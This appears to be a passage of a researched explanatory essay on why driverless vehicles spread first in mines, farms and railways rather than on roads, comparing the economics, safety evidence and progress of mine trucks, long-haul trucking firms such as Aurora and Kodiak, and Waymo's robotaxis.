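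Smaller mines have found it harder to benefit. Sapara and Morales (2025) note in *Panacea vs. practicality* that driverless equipment needs so much capital that often only large companies can afford it. Output can also fall at first, while staff learn new jobs.

### Are driverless mine trucks safer?

Rio Tinto said in 2018 that nobody had attributed an injury to its driverless trucks. Caterpillar said in *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) that its system had moved 8.6 billion tonnes with no reported injuries.

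But people have been hurt in crashes with driverless trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision at an open-pit mine in August 2014. The control room sent a truck around a loop that was in its software, but the turn wasn't marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck would turn, and suffered minor injuries in the collision. The regulator doesn't name the mine or the manufacturer, so the case doesn't directly contradict either company. A company could also blame this injury on the unmarked road and still say that its trucks had injured nobody.

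The measured difference in incidents is smaller than these claims suggest. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at a mine in Western Australia. Over five financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The most common hazard was drivers' lack of awareness for trucks with drivers, and road conditions for driverless trucks.

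Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a much better result from the same study, a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate over four years. Both results could be correct if incidents became rarer for trucks with and without drivers. The mine had only opened in 2013, and its staff may have got better at running it, in which case driverless trucks would explain only part of the fall. Rio Tinto has also reported about ten times fewer near-collisions at its driverless sites, though the company again chose those sites.

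Driverless trucks protect the people who used to sit in them. In one incident, lightning struck a truck and exploded a tyre, damaging the cab, but nobody was hurt. The remaining danger is to people nearby, who may trust the trucks too much. One driver of a light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than ten metres from a truck, probably assuming it would stop. The truck stopped, but it might not have on a wet road.

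### Australia first, then China

Australia had most of the world's driverless mine trucks in 2022, but China now has about two-thirds of them. The table uses counts by the research company GlobalData. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reported the counts for 2022, 2024 and 2025. The latest counts are from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

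| Date | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 706 | 69 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | – | 3,843 |

The 2026 count includes trucks that are ready to run without a driver but don't yet do so, which may exaggerate the latest rise. Even so, growth has beaten the forecasts. In 2022 the publication forecast just over 1,800 trucks by the end of 2025, and there were twice as many by July 2025. Robotaxi companies have usually forecast faster growth than they achieved.

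The order fits the theory of scarcity, since Australia, where labour is expensive, adopted driverless trucks before China, where it is cheaper. But Chinese mines would hardly have bought thousands of them if automation were profitable only at Australian wages. Chinese manufacturers also lead the market, with Tonly ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wages, because some Chinese mines may also have trouble hiring. At Yimin, for example, the temperature fell to −42°C during testing.

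### Farms

Tractors that steer themselves along a row by satellite, with a farmer in the cab, are now common. Manufacturers such as John Deere added this driver assistance to machines that farmers were already buying. Driverless machines came later. Deere has an automated machine for tillage (breaking up the soil). In 2025 its rival CNH began selling a driverless system for grain carts, which drive beside a combine harvester and collect the grain so that the harvester doesn't have to stop.

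In *The Autonomy Riddle*, a June 2025 article for the farm publisher DTN, Miller describes Taylor Nelson, a Nebraska farmer who spoke for Deere at a technology show in 2022. Nelson said there that a driverless tractor could till his fields during the harvest, when he was short of workers. He tested one on his farm, but three years later he had heard nothing more about it. He was concentrating on hiring skilled people because nothing that suited his farm seemed likely to be ready soon. One farmer's experience can't show how common this is, but Nelson still had no driverless tractor despite a shortage of workers and a fairly simple task.

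Driverless machines may not have saved him money anyway. Chad Fiechter, an economist at Purdue University, described a model that compared large driverless tractors and combines with human workers on corn and soybean farms. At $30 an hour, human labour was cheaper in every case. Fiechter warned that the model contained many assumptions, but the student working on it said they were "not even close" to finding a wage at which automation would pay.

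A tractor's short working season helps explain this. If autumn tillage takes 300 hours and the driver earns $30 an hour, removing the driver would save $9,000 a year. Removing the driver from a mine truck that works 6,000 hours a year would save $180,000 at the same wage.

Farm machines that work all year look more promising. Emily Mullen, a dairy farmer in Ohio, spent $250,000 on a robot that milks her 60 cows and saves her six hours a day in the milking parlour. At $30 an hour, she saves about $65,700 a year, so the robot would pay for itself in under four years. That estimate excludes repair costs and the 20% more milk she says her cows give. Monarch Tractor first sold its driver-optional tractors to vineyards. It turned to dairies after seeing how many hours they used the tractors to push feed back towards the cows, a job that is hard to fill at night. Sabanto, which converts ordinary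 tractors to run without a driver, does much of its business with sod farms, which mow every two days.

Many of the farm jobs that need the most labour are also hard to automate. Labour accounts for 12% of production expenses across all American farms, but 40% on fruit and nut farms and 42% in greenhouses and nurseries. Pethe, who is working with growers on machines to harvest iceberg lettuce, says hand harvesting makes up more than half the cost of bagged salad. People still cut the lettuce, even though growers find it increasingly hard to hire workers at wages they can afford. A machine would have to identify each head and cut it without damaging it. California's tomato growers automated their harvest only after a plant breeder had developed a tougher tomato.

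### Railways

A train follows a fixed track, and other traffic is supposed to keep out of its way. Human Transit argued in 2016 that vehicles on fixed routes were far easier to automate than cars, and noted that driverless passenger trains had run for over 30 years. If task difficulty decided the order of automation, trains would have become driverless long before anyone tried to automate a taxi.

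Many city trains became driverless before cars did. In a 2018 article in Undark, the computer scientist Jesse Dunietz counted more than 70 fully automated metro lines in 40 cities. Metros can gain a lot from automation because a few remote staff can supervise many trains, and trains can run more often without more drivers being hired. On many other lines, a computer drives the train, but a person still opens and closes the doors and presses a button to start it.

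Most main-line trains kept their drivers, partly because removing them would save little. Dale Lewis, a former executive at the American railway CSX, told Dunietz that a freight train can carry up to 300 truckloads across the country with seven two-person crews. Those 14 people do work that would take at least 300 truck drivers. Removing all 14 would therefore save less than a twentieth as many workers per load as removing truck drivers.

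Ashley Nunes, the MIT researcher, gave a political explanation. Governments pay for much of public transport, and he said that "the prospect of jobs being lost is politically very difficult to swallow." American railway unions have preserved jobs that new technology made unnecessary. Firemen, who shovelled coal on steam locomotives, remained compulsory crew for more than two decades after diesel engines replaced steam.

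Train staff also do more than drive. If a train carrying more than 1,000 passengers breaks down between stations, someone aboard has to look after them. Experienced drivers notice odd movements near the track before they become dangerous. Nunes could not find any safety-critical system that worked without people watching it in real time, and driverless metros still have remote operators who can take control.

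Rio Tinto removed the drivers from its ore trains, which run on a private railway in the Pilbara. Mining Journal's *Rio Tinto's rail robot delivers load* reports that the trains ran autonomously with a driver aboard from early 2017. The company made its first delivery without a driver in 2018, after the regulator approved the system.

A typical round trip is about 800 kilometres and takes 40 hours, so each train needed several drivers in turn. Dunietz considered the project worthwhile only because changing drivers in the middle of the outback was so expensive. According to Rio Tinto, the project cost $940 million, or $4.7 million for each of the network's roughly 200 locomotives. To earn 10% a year, it has to save $94 million a year. If each driver cost $200,000 a year, the company would need 470 fewer drivers to save that much on wages alone. Rio Tinto also expected fewer bottlenecks, which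 would let the same trains carry more ore.

### Simple tasks or scarce workers?

Mines have both simple tasks and scarce workers, so it is impossible to tell from them which matters more for automation. On farms and railways, one is more often present without the other. Lettuce growers are short of workers, but the work is hard to automate, so people still do it. American freight trains are simpler to drive than cars, but they still have crews because so few people move so much cargo that there is less need to replace them.

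Rio Tinto's choices suggest that ease of driving did not determine which vehicles it automated first. The company started using driverless trucks in the Pilbara ten years before driverless trains, although a train is easier to drive and it was hiring for both jobs in the same remote region. The trains needed approval, which may have delayed them. Rio Tinto also had more truck drivers than train drivers to replace. The OECD reports that the company had almost 400 haul trucks there in 2017, and at four drivers per truck, it would need about 1,600 drivers.

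The cost of the labor each machine replaces seems to explain these cases better than labor scarcity alone. That cost depends on pay, the hours the machine works and the number of people otherwise needed to operate it. A driverless mine truck replaces about four well-paid people, while a driverless tractor used for tillage replaces one person for a few weeks.

By this measure, a robotaxi is a better candidate than the critics suggest. At 190 miles a day and an average of 15 miles an hour, a Waymo car works nearly 13 hours a day, or about 4,600 hours a year, which is much closer to a mine truck's hours than a tractor's. A taxi driver earns less than a miner, and the car carries no passenger for some of those hours, but it replaces far more than one full-time job. The weakness of robotaxis as a first market was the difficulty of driving in a city.

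Pethe's list should also include politics. A public railway with a controlled track and decades of experience can still keep its drivers because voters and unions want them. Mining companies could make most of these decisions privately.

### Why investors still chose cars

Driving was easier to automate in mines than on roads, but the market for driverless mine trucks is small. The table compares this market with those for driverless road vehicles, using figures for taxis and commercial drivers from earlier sections.

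| Market | Size |
|---|---|
| Rio Tinto's Pilbara railway | about 200 locomotives |
| Rio Tinto's Pilbara haul trucks, 2017 | almost 400 |
| Driverless or driverless-ready haul trucks worldwide, July 2026 | 5,684 |
| Robotaxis of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide, autumn 2026 | about 9,000 |
| Commercial vehicle drivers in the United States | over three million |
| Registered ride-hailing cars in China | over three million |

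Three robotaxi companies already have more driverless vehicles than all the world's mines. Mines could still automate many more trucks. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* cites an estimate that well over 10% of Australia's haul trucks were driverless or ready to be. Australia had about 1,000 such trucks in 2025, so it probably has fewer than 10,000 haul trucks in total. Even automating all of them would create a fleet only half the size that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027.

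Suppose a driverless mine truck saves $500,000 a year, after paying for its equipment and remaining labour. All 5,684 trucks would save about $2.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $3 billion a year needed to repay the $30 billion development cost in the earlier example. The $500,000 figure is generous, since most of the trucks are in China, where drivers cost less. Saving only $5,000 a year on each of three million American drivers would save $15 billion a year.

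A company that spent only $1 billion on development would need to earn $100 million a year, or the savings from 200 trucks. But the whole mining market could not provide the $12.6 billion a year that Waymo needs to justify its valuation.

Start-ups also had little room in mining. Robotics & Automation News' *Heavy-duty autonomy in controlled, off-road environments delivers efficiency and safety gains* says that established manufacturers had already captured much of the value. Komatsu and Caterpillar made the trucks, knew the customers and could sell the driverless system with the vehicle. A newcomer can fit its software to other companies' trucks, as Levandowski's Pronto does, but Pronto's agreement with the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials covers just over 100 trucks in three years. Even Caterpillar had only 690 driverless trucks at the end of 2024, according to International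 Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025).

A small market could still have been the right place to begin if it had led to larger ones. Halder proposed such a sequence in 2019 in *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs*. Developers would extend technology that worked in mines and factories to closed routes, such as those in retirement communities, then to highways, and finally to passenger cars on any road. Halder ran SafeAI, which automates industrial vehicles, so the plan suited his company. Success in mines might have paid for some of the later work and reassured the public.

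But Waymo reached city streets without working in a mine first, and some developers of driverless mine trucks have learned from self-driving cars. The researchers at Yimin had little data from bad weather, so they used recordings from self-driving cars on public roads to simulate rain, fog and snow for their trucks.

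## Are long-haul trucks a better first market than taxis?

In the summer of 2026, Waymo had thousands of cars, while the two leading American driverless-truck companies had about 60 trucks between them. Yet long-haul trucking had looked like a better first market than taxis for both of the critics' reasons. Highways are simpler than city streets, and freight companies have complained for decades that they cannot find enough drivers.

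### Why highways look easier

On a highway, traffic beside the truck moves in the same direction, and there are few pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Trucks can also repeat one route. If a company hauls 1,000 loads over the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, its trucks pass the same ramps and bridges each time, while a taxi goes wherever its passenger asks within the operating area. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, adds that hiring drivers is getting harder despite good wages.

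A driverless truck also doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. Federal rules let a driver spend 11 hours at the wheel and then require ten hours off. At 60 miles an hour, a driverless truck could cover 1,000 miles, roughly the distance from Fort Worth to Phoenix, in nearly 17 hours. A lone driver would take about 27 hours because of the required break. Driverless mine trucks gain from longer hours in the same way.

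Highways have their own rare cases, such as a shredded tyre in the lane or someone changing a wheel on the shoulder. The truck company Aurora had to test its system in dust storms before running from Fort Worth to El Paso. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its sensors have twice the range of cameras in dense dust. Although freeways involve fewer kinds of encounter, they were evidently not the easy place to begin. Waymo started offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, five years after its first service, and freeway construction zones later led to a recall.

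### Weight, speed and nowhere to stop

A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds. At 65 miles an hour it needs about 525 feet to stop, compared with 316 for a car, according to Utah's transport department. The truck's software therefore has to recognise a stalled car from about 525 feet away, including at night. If it recognises the car later, the truck can avoid a collision only by swerving, and a hard swerve may roll the trailer. A robotaxi on a 25-mile-an-hour street can stop in well under 100 feet.

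Mistakes also do more damage at this weight and speed. A moving vehicle's energy grows with its weight and the square of its speed, so the loaded truck carries more than 100 times as much energy as a 5,000-pound car at 25 miles an hour.

A robotaxi that can't determine what to do can usually stop and get help, though this annoys the drivers behind it, but a truck that stops in a highway lane may cause a fatal collision. The shoulder may be narrow, or missing on a bridge or beside roadworks, so after a fault the truck has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place. This requires backup brakes, steering and power.

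American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which nobody can do if the cab is empty. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in December 2024, Aurora sued, and the regulator granted a waiver in October 2025.

Trucks also have to get from the highway to a warehouse. Companies can keep driverless trucks off city streets by having a human driver haul the trailer for the first and last miles, but each handover costs money. If each handover costs $150, the two add $1.25 a mile to a 240-mile trip but only 30 cents a mile to a 1,000-mile trip. Driverless trucks should therefore save most on long routes, where they also gain most from not having to stop for a driver to rest.

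### Is there a shortage of drivers?

The American Trucking Associations, which represents freight companies, calculates the driver shortage by subtracting the number of drivers the industry has from the number it estimates would be needed to carry the available freight. In 2021 it put the shortage at 80,000 and expected this to double by 2030. It blames retirements, the minimum age of 21 for driving across state lines, and applicants' failed drug tests and poor driving records.

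Economists object that this calculation leaves out pay. If companies paid more, some people would switch to trucking from other jobs, and some freight would no longer be worth sending by truck. Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco tested whether the market works this way in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), using two large government surveys. They found that people moved between truck driving and other manual jobs much as they did between manual jobs in general. The market for drivers was often tight, but they saw no reason why higher pay would not attract more drivers over time.

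Their data cover both drivers who sleep at home every night and those who are away for weeks, so one part of the industry could have a shortage that doesn't show up in the average. Any shortage is most likely in long-distance truckload work, in which a driver takes a full trailer for a single customer. Turnover at the large companies that do this work averaged 94% a year from 1995 to 2017. At that rate, a company with 1,000 driving jobs had to hire about 940 people a year to stay the same size.

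The sociologist Steve Viscelli took one of these jobs to find out why people leave, and described it in *The Big Rig* (2016). Companies paid by the mile, so drivers earned little or nothing for the hours they spent waiting at warehouses. They worked very long weeks and slept in their trucks. Viscelli thinks the industry easily finds people who want to drive, but wears them out and then has to replace them.

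The industry also wastes much of its drivers' time. David Correll, a researcher at MIT, found that long-haul drivers spend about six and a half hours a day driving, although the law allows 11. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, so adding 80,000 would increase the workforce by 4%. The effect would be the same if each existing driver drove 16 more minutes a day, and faster loading at warehouses could free up that time.

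Driverless trucks could save companies money even without a true shortage of drivers. Drivers' pay and benefits cost about $1 a mile in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, or $100,000 a year for a truck that covers 100,000 miles. If recruiting and training each replacement costs $10,000, turnover of 94% adds $9,400 a year for every driving job. A driverless truck would save this money too, but better working conditions might also save it, at a much lower development cost.

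### English tests and foreign drivers' licences

New American rules may make drivers scarcer. Commercial drivers have long had to know enough English to read road signs and talk to officials, but in June 2025 inspectors resumed taking drivers off the road for failing to meet this requirement. By late October they had removed more than 7,000 drivers, about one in 500 of those licensed to drive commercially between states.

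A change to licensing could affect far more people. States had issued about 200,000 commercial licences to foreigners with permission to work in the United States. In September 2025 the federal regulator restricted these licences to people with one of three kinds of visa, which excluded asylum seekers and refugees, among others. The regulator expected about 194,000 drivers, or about 5% of interstate drivers, to lose their licences over roughly two years as renewals came due. A court suspended the rule in November, and the government issued a final version in February 2026.

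The 7,000 figure counts drivers stopped at the roadside and the 194,000 figure is a forecast, so neither measures how far the supply of drivers has fallen. Someone who fails an English test may pass a later one, and other people may take up driving if pay rises. Freight demand was also weak in 2025, so companies could lose some drivers without running short. Rising pay without an increase in freight would be better evidence that drivers are scarce.

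When the bracero programme ended in 1964, farm pay hardly changed because growers could switch to machines and other crops. Freight companies cannot yet replace drivers with machines, because nobody can sell them driverless trucks by the thousand. Losing foreign drivers is therefore more likely to raise pay in trucking, at least at first, and higher pay would make driverless trucks more valuable once they are on sale.

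### Starsky Robotics

Starsky Robotics tried to make money by automating only highway driving, the easy part of trucking. For the first and last miles, people in an office watched video from the truck's cameras and drove it by remote control. They steered the truck themselves, whereas Waymo's remote assistants mostly answer questions. The software never had to handle a loading yard, and the drivers could go home after a shift. If Viscelli is right about why people quit, being able to go home would have made the job much easier to fill.

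In June 2019, a Starsky truck drove 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike with nobody aboard, almost six years before Aurora launched its service. Starsky closed nine months later, having raised about $20 million, which is less than Aurora now loses in a week.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, explained the failure in an essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He thought machine learning was not improving as investors had expected, and that each further improvement cost far more than the one before. Starsky had put much of its effort into proving the truck was safe, but investors were more excited by new features. They also disliked the idea of owning a low-margin trucking company. He blamed timing most, because freight was in a recession and investors had begun to lose faith in self-driving vehicles.

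Seltz-Axmacher was right that highway driving would take longer to automate than investors hoped, though as Starsky's founder he had an obvious reason to blame timing. The company's short trip in Florida proved little about safety. Using remote drivers narrowed the task, but Starsky still had to prove that a heavy truck could drive itself at highway speed.

### Aurora and its observers

Aurora, run by Chris Urmson, formerly of Google's self-driving car project, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel at the end of April 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a human observer back in the cab because it was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora agreed but maintained that the observer was not there to drive and that the truck was safe without one.

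Aurora kept counting these trips as driverless. According to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it had driven 100,000 such miles with five trucks by October 2025, and more than 250,000 by January 2026. Paxton puts the total at 440,000 by June. An observer was aboard for nearly all of these miles, so the service, like Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, was not fully driverless.

To remove the observer, Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to install its equipment. It had hoped to start running them in the second quarter of 2026 but did not start until late July. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora then had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of which were the new International trucks. Paccar still had no plan to remove drivers from its own automated trucks, while Volvo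 planned to do so in early 2027.

Aurora had ten routes by February and expected to end the year with about 200 trucks, eight times as many as in July. Aurora (2026) announced that Roush could fit out 1,000 trucks a year starting in October. Factory capacity may be less of an obstacle than it was, but few driverless-vehicle companies have met a target like this on time.

The company's finances are much weaker than its order book. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2 million, spent $211 million on research and development, and lost $270 million. Its operations used $225 million in cash, and it had nearly $1.2 billion left, enough for a little over five quarters at that rate.

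CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it owns the truck and carries the freight itself. From 2027 it wants customers to own the trucks and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system. At 85 cents, the system would cost about 15 cents a mile less than a human driver, so customers would save money even without a driver shortage, provided the handovers at each end cost less than that difference.

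Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, or about 550 miles a day, roughly twice what one driver covers. At that mileage, each truck would earn Aurora $170,000 a year under the cheaper arrangement, and Aurora would need about 5,000 trucks to cover its current research spending alone. The trucking company Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding for 500.

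The world's mines have slightly more than 5,000 driverless and driverless-ready trucks, while the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. If driverless trucks work as planned, the long-haul market is therefore large enough to repay development costs that mining could not.

### Kodiak and the oilfield

Kodiak AI has come closer to following the order the critics recommend. Since December 2024 its trucks have hauled for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. They drive slowly, mostly on private roads, with nobody in the cab. CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reports that customers had 37 of these trucks by the end of September 2026, and that they had done about 58,000 hours of paid work.

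If Kodiak's trucks averaged 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, they have covered over a million miles, more than twice Aurora's total in June. Kodiak has also needed less money than Aurora. But the oilfield work brings in little money. Kodiak's revenue was $3.5 million in the second quarter (Sanders 2026, *Kodiak AI Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*). It fell to $3 million in the third, which was still 286% more than a year earlier (Wallace 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). In November Kodiak agreed to equip 75 trucks for another customer, DTL Transport, which would triple the fleet.

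Kodiak now wants to move onto the highway, where there is far more freight. Its first route will be Dallas to Houston, which its trucks can already complete without human intervention, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). It plans to start carrying goods for IKEA with no one in the cab by the end of 2026. It had not yet done so at the beginning of December, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

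Kodiak AI (2026) reports how much of its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe on highways, is complete. The share rose from 84% in February to 93% in August and 99% by the end of October. The figure measures how much of the planned work Kodiak has finished, not how reliably its trucks drive, and the remaining 1% may be the hardest part.

Kodiak uses the same software in the oilfield and on the highway, and says that its highway safety case builds on the one for the oilfield. An easier market can evidently help a company prepare for a harder one, but Kodiak still had to make a separate safety case for the highway after nearly two years of running trucks without drivers in the oilfield.

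### How far ahead are robotaxis?

The table compares Waymo with the two truck companies, using the latest figures for each.

| | Waymo | Aurora | Kodiak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, 2026 | about 4,000 (October) | 25 (July) | 37 (September) |
| Driving | 271.3 million miles (June) | 440,000 miles (June) | 58,000 hours (September) |
| Person aboard to monitor | no | yes, for nearly all of these miles | no |
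| Where | city streets and some freeways | highways | mostly private oilfield roads |

Waymo had driven more than 600 times as far as Aurora. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drove farther in a day than Aurora had in 14 months.

The gap between Waymo and Aurora looks smaller after allowing for the age of their services. Waymo also drove fewer than a million driverless miles in 2021 and 2022 together, so Aurora's first 14 months were not unusually slow. Aurora launched eight years after its founding in 2017, while Google's project took 11 years to reach the public. This partly supports the critics, but Aurora began with engineers and methods that earlier projects had funded, and it had to put a person back in the cab.

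### Why did taxis get ahead?

Regulation explains part of the difference. California did not allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks on its roads until 2026, which kept the trucks away from the country's busiest container ports. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued to overturn the new rules. But Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and it has more than enough freight for a few dozen trucks.

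Money mattered too. Starsky might have lasted longer with a parent as rich as Alphabet, and Aurora has to keep persuading investors to cover losses of about $1 billion a year. But lack of money cannot have been trucking's only problem, because Waymo had Alphabet's money and still put its trucking project aside in July 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers by then, so it may simply have backed the business that was further along.

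Taxis may be the easier first market because a robotaxi company can begin on slow streets. It can open in one suburb, where most mistakes cause only minor damage, and add faster roads as its cars improve. A long-haul truck has to travel at full speed from its first driverless load, since driving at 25 miles an hour on the interstate would be hazardous, and its weight makes a crash at full speed more dangerous. Kodiak did find slower work for its trucks, but that work is off the highway.

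The severity of truck crashes also makes evidence of safety harder to collect. By June Aurora had driven little more than a quarter of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires for ordinary traffic, though the requirement for trucks would differ. Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system, but that excludes any it blames on other drivers. Ordinary crashes are also a poorer guide to how dangerous a truck is, because a single truck crash can kill several people.

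Robotaxis also had a commercial advantage, because some passengers pay more for a ride without a driver. Freight customers will buy driverless service only if it is cheaper, faster or more reliable, so self-driving truck companies had to compete on cost from the beginning.
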